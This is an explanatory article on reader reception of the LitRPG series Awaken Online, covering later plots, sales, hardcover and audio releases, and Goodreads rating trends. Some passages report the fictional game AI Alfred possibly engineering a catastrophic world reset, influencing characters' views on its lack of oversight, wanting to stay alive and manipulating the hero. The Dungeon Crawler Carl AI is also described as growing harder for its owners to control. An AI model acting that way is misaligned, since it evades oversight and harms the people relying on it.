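Bastion fights from inside the game, controlling thousands of other players as if they were copies of herself. Jason faces her alone and fails to stop her from breaking a green sphere. The game survives, but its world goes back a hundred years, and the Avatars of that time return with their cities and armies. One Goodreads reviewer says the reset also wipes out nearly all the NPCs, including some whom players loved or were dating, and calls this mass genocide. *Hellion* deals at length with whether these characters are people, and if they are, Bastion's remedy is far worse than anything the CPSC accused Alfred of doing.

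The same reviewer attributes the event to Alfred's belief that people progress or come together only when they have something to oppose. Others weren't sure whether Alfred planned the event, allowed it or was its victim. Either way, the event does little harm to the game as a business. Quarrelling Avatars become allies, and a huge crowd logs in to watch the world end.

In *Timeless* (2023), the game unfreezes the account of Arcadia Landrey, the Avatar of earth, and she offers Jason a chance to repair things by traveling into the game's past. The time travel takes up most of the novel. Jack Vinson, on Goodreads, thought the story ended roughly where it began, with Jason and his friends in trouble inside and outside the game. Bastion has failed, and Alfred still has its players. *Crucible* continues from there, with the ancient Avatars attacking on all sides.

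### Readers on the regulator

Some readers think the books are unfair to the characters who question the game. In a 2019 Goodreads review of *Dominion*, Bonhomous objected that lying and murder go unpunished while "the bad people are the parents and the oversight committee", who are only trying to find out whether a product is safe. The reviewer found no counter-argument and no sane voice in the novel.

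Other readers admired the same chapters. Miles loved watching Jason deal with the court and his parents, and Narilka was impressed by how the hearing brought home "just how much of an impact Alfred is having on the players". Their reactions partly answer Bonhomous's complaint. The book does include a case against Alfred, in the testimony and in Riley's wish to quit, and it convinced Andrew G. But readers mostly see that case from the point of view of Jason, who resents everyone who makes it. Bonhomous's complaint also looks stronger after *Armageddon*, where the game's most determined critic becomes the final monster the heroes fight.

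The reviewer who asked what the CPSC could still do was troubled by how calmly the other characters accept a game with no oversight, and suspected that Alfred might be influencing their thoughts about the lack of oversight too.

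## Readers and the LitRPG market, 2016 to 2026

A small part of the audience for *Awaken Online* wants someone to regulate Alfred. Many more readers write about the battles, the undead and how much they hate Alex. The series began as a first-time novelist's self-published e-book. By 2026 it had two audio versions of the first novel, a hardcover deal and more than 76,000 ratings on Goodreads.

### From e-book to hardcover

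*Catharsis* found readers quickly. In March 2017, when *Precipice* came out eight months after it, Slaughter reported that *Catharsis* had 1,000 Amazon reviews, almost all of them five-star. His notice was promotional and quoted only praise, including one fan's prediction that the book would be "considered a milestone in LitRPG history".

Sceptical reviews soon appeared on Goodreads. Matt Ward, who had looked for the best place to start with LitRPG, gave *Catharsis* one star in November 2017, partly to counteract other readers' enthusiasm. In 2018, another reader suspected that either the genre's standards were very low or someone was manipulating the ratings. That reader offered no evidence of manipulation, and the ratings may be high because most people who seek out LitRPG novels already like the genre.

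David Stifel narrated the audiobook of *Catharsis*, which lasts more than sixteen hours, and he was still narrating the series when *Crucible* reached Audible in 2026. Game notices are awkward in audio because a listener can't skim them. The producers put a beep before each one. In a 2017 review posted on Goodreads, the site AudioBookReviewer liked the beeps and Stifel's deep voice. Soo, another Goodreads reviewer, thought Stifel made the weaker passages sound worse and advised people to read the e-book.

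Soundbooth Theater, the audio company behind the *Dungeon Crawler Carl* recordings, began releasing a second version of *Catharsis* in the summer of 2026. Ryan H. Reid narrates it, and the company calls it "Cinematic". *Episode 1* came out on 18 June and *Episode 2* a week later, each a little over an hour long. The company listed the full season of eight episodes for 27 August.

Sales are less certain. The publisher claims "hundreds of thousands of copies sold" for the series in its description on Simon & Schuster's site. The description of *Crucible* on Goodreads puts the number at more than a million, and the one on Audible includes both figures. The larger figure is probably newer, and the older wording was probably left in by mistake.

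Both figures count copies across the whole series, so a fan who bought all fifteen books counts fifteen times. *Catharsis*, the first book, has a little over a fifth of the series' ratings on Bagwell's Goodreads page. If sales followed the same pattern, it would account for roughly 220,000 of a million copies. This estimate is rough because many people can read and rate the books without buying them. BingeBooks lists *Catharsis* as free to subscribers of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book lending service, and a reader noted on Goodreads that Amazon was giving away seven of the books on 22 March 2020.

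The hardcovers belong to an imprint that Aethon Books and Vault Comics set up to bring successful e-books and audiobooks into ordinary bookshops. According to Vault Comics' *Aethon & Vault Announce Full List of 2025 and 2026 Novels*, the books on its list had already sold more than twenty million copies in those formats. Simon & Schuster distributes the hardcovers.

Aethon Books' *LitRPG & Fantasy Hardcovers Coming in 2026 through Aethon & Vault!* (2025) lists *Catharsis* for 11 August 2026, as does BingeBooks. Simon & Schuster's Australian site gives 15 September, probably because the book was due in Australia later. Massive Bookshop's *Awaken Online, Book 2* lists *Precipice* for 13 October, and Simon & Schuster prices each hardcover at $30. Distribution doesn't guarantee that shops will stock the books, and Aethon urged fans to order early because interest before publication would persuade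 more shops to do so.

### What the Goodreads ratings show

Goodreads users can rate a book from one to five stars, with or without a written review. These figures cover seven of the eight main novels, with averages calculated from the star counts where Goodreads gives them.

| Novel | Date of figures | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Catharsis* | 30 April 2026 | 16,806 | 4.37 |
| *Precipice* | Around the end of 2025 | 11,072 | 4.42 |
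| *Evolution* | Around the end of 2025 | 7,858 | 4.38 |
| *Dominion* | January 2026 | 6,155 | 4.41 |
| *Hellion* | January 2026 | 3,729 | 4.67 |
| *Armageddon* | March 2026 | 2,452 | 4.53 |
| *Crucible* | Late March 2026 | 320 | 4.73 |

*Hellion* has less than a quarter as many ratings as *Catharsis* but a much higher average. It may be a better book, or the average may be higher because people who disliked the earlier books stopped reading the series.

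Suppose 100 people read the first book in a series. Sixty give it five stars and forty give it three, for an average of 4.2. The forty then stop reading the series. The second book is slightly worse, so ten of the remaining sixty give it four stars and the rest give it five. Its average is 4.83, although nobody liked it more than the first book and ten people liked it less.

The same thing could have happened here. On Goodreads, 9,422 people gave *Catharsis* five stars, more than twice the number who rated *Hellion* at all. So everyone who rated *Hellion* could have given the first book five stars, in which case about a quarter of them liked *Hellion* less.

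Drop-out can't be the whole explanation, however. Between *Catharsis* and *Dominion*, the number of ratings fell by more than 60 percent, but the average barely moved. The average then jumped for *Hellion* and fell again for *Armageddon*, which had a third fewer ratings. The Tarot trilogy is an even clearer case. On Bagwell's Goodreads page, *Flame* has about 31 percent fewer ratings than *Ember*, and the average fell from 4.50 to 4.32. If drop-out were the only cause, the average should have risen. The readers who stayed evidently still gave lower ratings to books they liked less.

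Some readers who gave up on the series explained why in their reviews. A reviewer named Kacy wrote in 2018 that *Catharsis* was exactly how LitRPG should be written. Six months later Kacy called *Dominion* the weakest book so far, and in 2021 gave up on *Hellion* at 48 percent, complaining that Bagwell had almost forgotten the levelling system and should have ended the series at book three. J.D. Heskin had loved the earlier main novels but quit after *Dominion*, accusing Bagwell of undoing the story's progress to sell more books. By the time *Crucible* appeared, the people likely to buy an eighth novel of more than 800 pages within a month of its release were mostly devoted fans, so its very high average rating comes mainly from them.

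The numbers also contain little information about who the readers are. The written reviews help slightly, since they include one from a parent looking for a series for her boys, several from other novelists and two in Persian. One of the Persian reviewers, Amir eezy, read a translation during the Iranian new year holiday in 2024 and thought the book was really about power and the absence of justice. Amir wrote that the privileged can rely on money and connections outside the game but not inside it. Star ratings don't show what readers think of AI either, since one reader may give five stars for the exploding zombies and another for Alfred.

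### Praise and complaints

Most admirers of *Catharsis* enjoy being on the villain's side. AudioBookReviewer compared it to *The Lord of the Rings* told from Mordor's point of view. Starch, who reviewed it on Goodreads in January 2026, thought it "nowhere near good" overall but admired how Jason reacts when the game labels him evil for murdering its characters. Jason thinks it over, decides he is fine with that and carries on. Bagwell presents him as an ordinary boy playing a video game, and Starch wasn't sure any other book had done this.

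Readers like how Jason wins, too. The novelist Gilbert Stack wrote that in the final battle, Jason rallies his city and frightens the attackers with psychological warfare, while Alex, the opposing commander, bullies his way forward without much of a plan. Stack also credited Bagwell with fixing a common weakness in the genre, where heroes mature inside a game but that growth hardly affects their lives outside it.

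Some reviewers would gladly play Awaken Online themselves. The Weatherwax reviewer wanted the game to exist "so badly", despite knowing about the pain and Alfred's access to memories. Michael, writing in 2022, couldn't see why anyone would sign up for a game that gives people jolts of pain, and was reminded of electric shock treatment. That objection is sensible, but the Weatherwax reviewer's enthusiasm makes it easier to believe that crowds would put on Cerillion's headsets, as they do in the novels.

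Even readers who enjoyed Awaken Online often complain about its prose. Ward liked the story but listed faults ranging from misplaced quotation marks to flat dialogue. He compared Bagwell to a ten-year-old who gets through a difficult violin concerto at home, a performance the family enjoys but nobody should sell tickets to. A reviewer in March 2017 similarly found the writing bad but the story hard to put down.

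The school chapters also put readers off. One scoffed at the idea that Jason was the poor kid when both his parents are attorneys. Montzalee Wittmann defended the slow start because it establishes who the characters are outside the game, which matters later. Alex has fewer defenders. Hiu Gregg thought him worse than many terrible comic book villains. The Weatherwax reviewer found his history unconvincing. His dying mother slaps him and calls him weak, and his father rebukes him for crying at her funeral, but the reviewer objected that cruel parents don't explain why a boy would gut the family dog.

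Readers had different complaints about *Dominion*. Its romance depends on a misunderstanding in which Jason is convinced that Riley has a boyfriend and Riley misreads something he said. Miles complained on Goodreads that the plot couldn't move until they sorted this out, which took about half the book. The hearing bored others. Katrina Jørgensen said it drove her crazy, and Kaylee didn't want court scenes in any book, especially a LitRPG one.

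But another reader of *Dominion* found the story outside the game far more interesting than the one inside. One reviewer of *Hellion* sped through the fights to get back to the court case. By then Bagwell was writing for two audiences, one that wanted more about the attempt to oversee Alfred and one that wanted to skip it.

### How often reviewers mention Alfred

In April 2026, the first page of Goodreads reviews for *Catharsis* had 29 written reviews, of which seven mentioned the AI and two called it Alfred. Only one of the 18 reviews of *Crucible* posted by late March mentions Alfred. It clearly isn't the first thing most of these reviewers want to talk about. However, neither sample is random, and many of the reviews are only a few lines long, so a reader who didn't mention Alfred may still have found it interesting.

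This is partly because much of what *Catharsis* reveals about Alfred comes in the passages about Claire and Robert. Gareth Otton, who gave up about a third of the way through, sensed a bigger message in those passages but wasn't engaged enough to wait for it. The hardcover's description at Simon & Schuster mentions a loner, an outcast, a villain and "lots of skeletons", but not an AI. Kacy complained on Goodreads that Alfred was almost absent even from *Dominion*, where the plot turns to the AI's trial.

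For a few readers, though, Alfred is the main attraction. Lindsey disliked the opening of *Catharsis* but said the AI kept her reading until she cared about Jason. On a third reading, a reviewer called R. began to wonder whether an AI can tell good from evil, and came to agree with Claire as much as with Robert. In a long review of *Armageddon*, one reader asks whether Alfred and the NPCs deserve human rights, and whether Alfred's present situation would then amount to slavery. The question is unusual, since most complaints about Alfred concern what it does to people.

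Ryan Denson's review of *Crucible* has the most developed argument. The novel lets players split their consciousness, which harms Jason, and Denson connects this with Alfred, whose mind is divided millions of times across the game world. Despite this division, Denson finds a recognisable single identity in Alfred's wish to stay alive and its obsession with reality television, but thinks its many identities explain how it can be both ally and antagonist. That explanation isn't needed, since a single Alfred could help Jason and manipulate him for the same reason.

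### Beside *Dungeon Crawler Carl*

*Awaken Online* was an early success for English-language LitRPG, but *Dungeon Crawler Carl* brought the genre to a much wider public. Matt Dinniman self-published the first novel in 2020, and Ace, an imprint of Penguin Random House, began publishing the series in hardcover in 2024. Aethon Books evidently hopes some of those readers will try its own books. In its 2025 announcement, Aethon promises to take LitRPG "mainstream" and includes the tag "dungeon crawler carl", although it doesn't publish that series. Massive Bookshop pitches *Precipice* more broadly, to fans of *Ready Player One*, the academy fantasy *The Will of the Many* and the young adult thriller *Warcross*.

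Virtual reality games are now one LitRPG setting among many. Of the eleven books in Aethon's autumn 2026 hardcover list, only *Ascend Online* and *New Era Online* center on one. Aethon sells both partly on their age, calling the first "foundational" and crediting the second with helping to define the genre. In several of the others, the hero is sent to a new world or reborn there. Shemer Kuznits, the author of *New Era Online*, left an enthusiastic review of *Hellion* on Goodreads.

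In Dinniman's story, aliens destroy human civilisation and force the survivors through a deadly dungeon for a broadcast audience. The dungeon is real, so the hero can't log out, and anyone who dies there stays dead. This avoids a problem some readers had with *Catharsis*. Gregg never felt that Jason, who can die in the game and come back, was in danger, and Otton thought LitRPG novels in general failed to give readers a reason to care who wins.

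*Dungeon Crawler Carl* also has a powerful AI, which runs the dungeon and becomes harder for its owners to control. Readers meet it every few pages because it writes the game's notices, insulting the contestants and handing out prizes, whereas Alfred prefers to speak through a cat.
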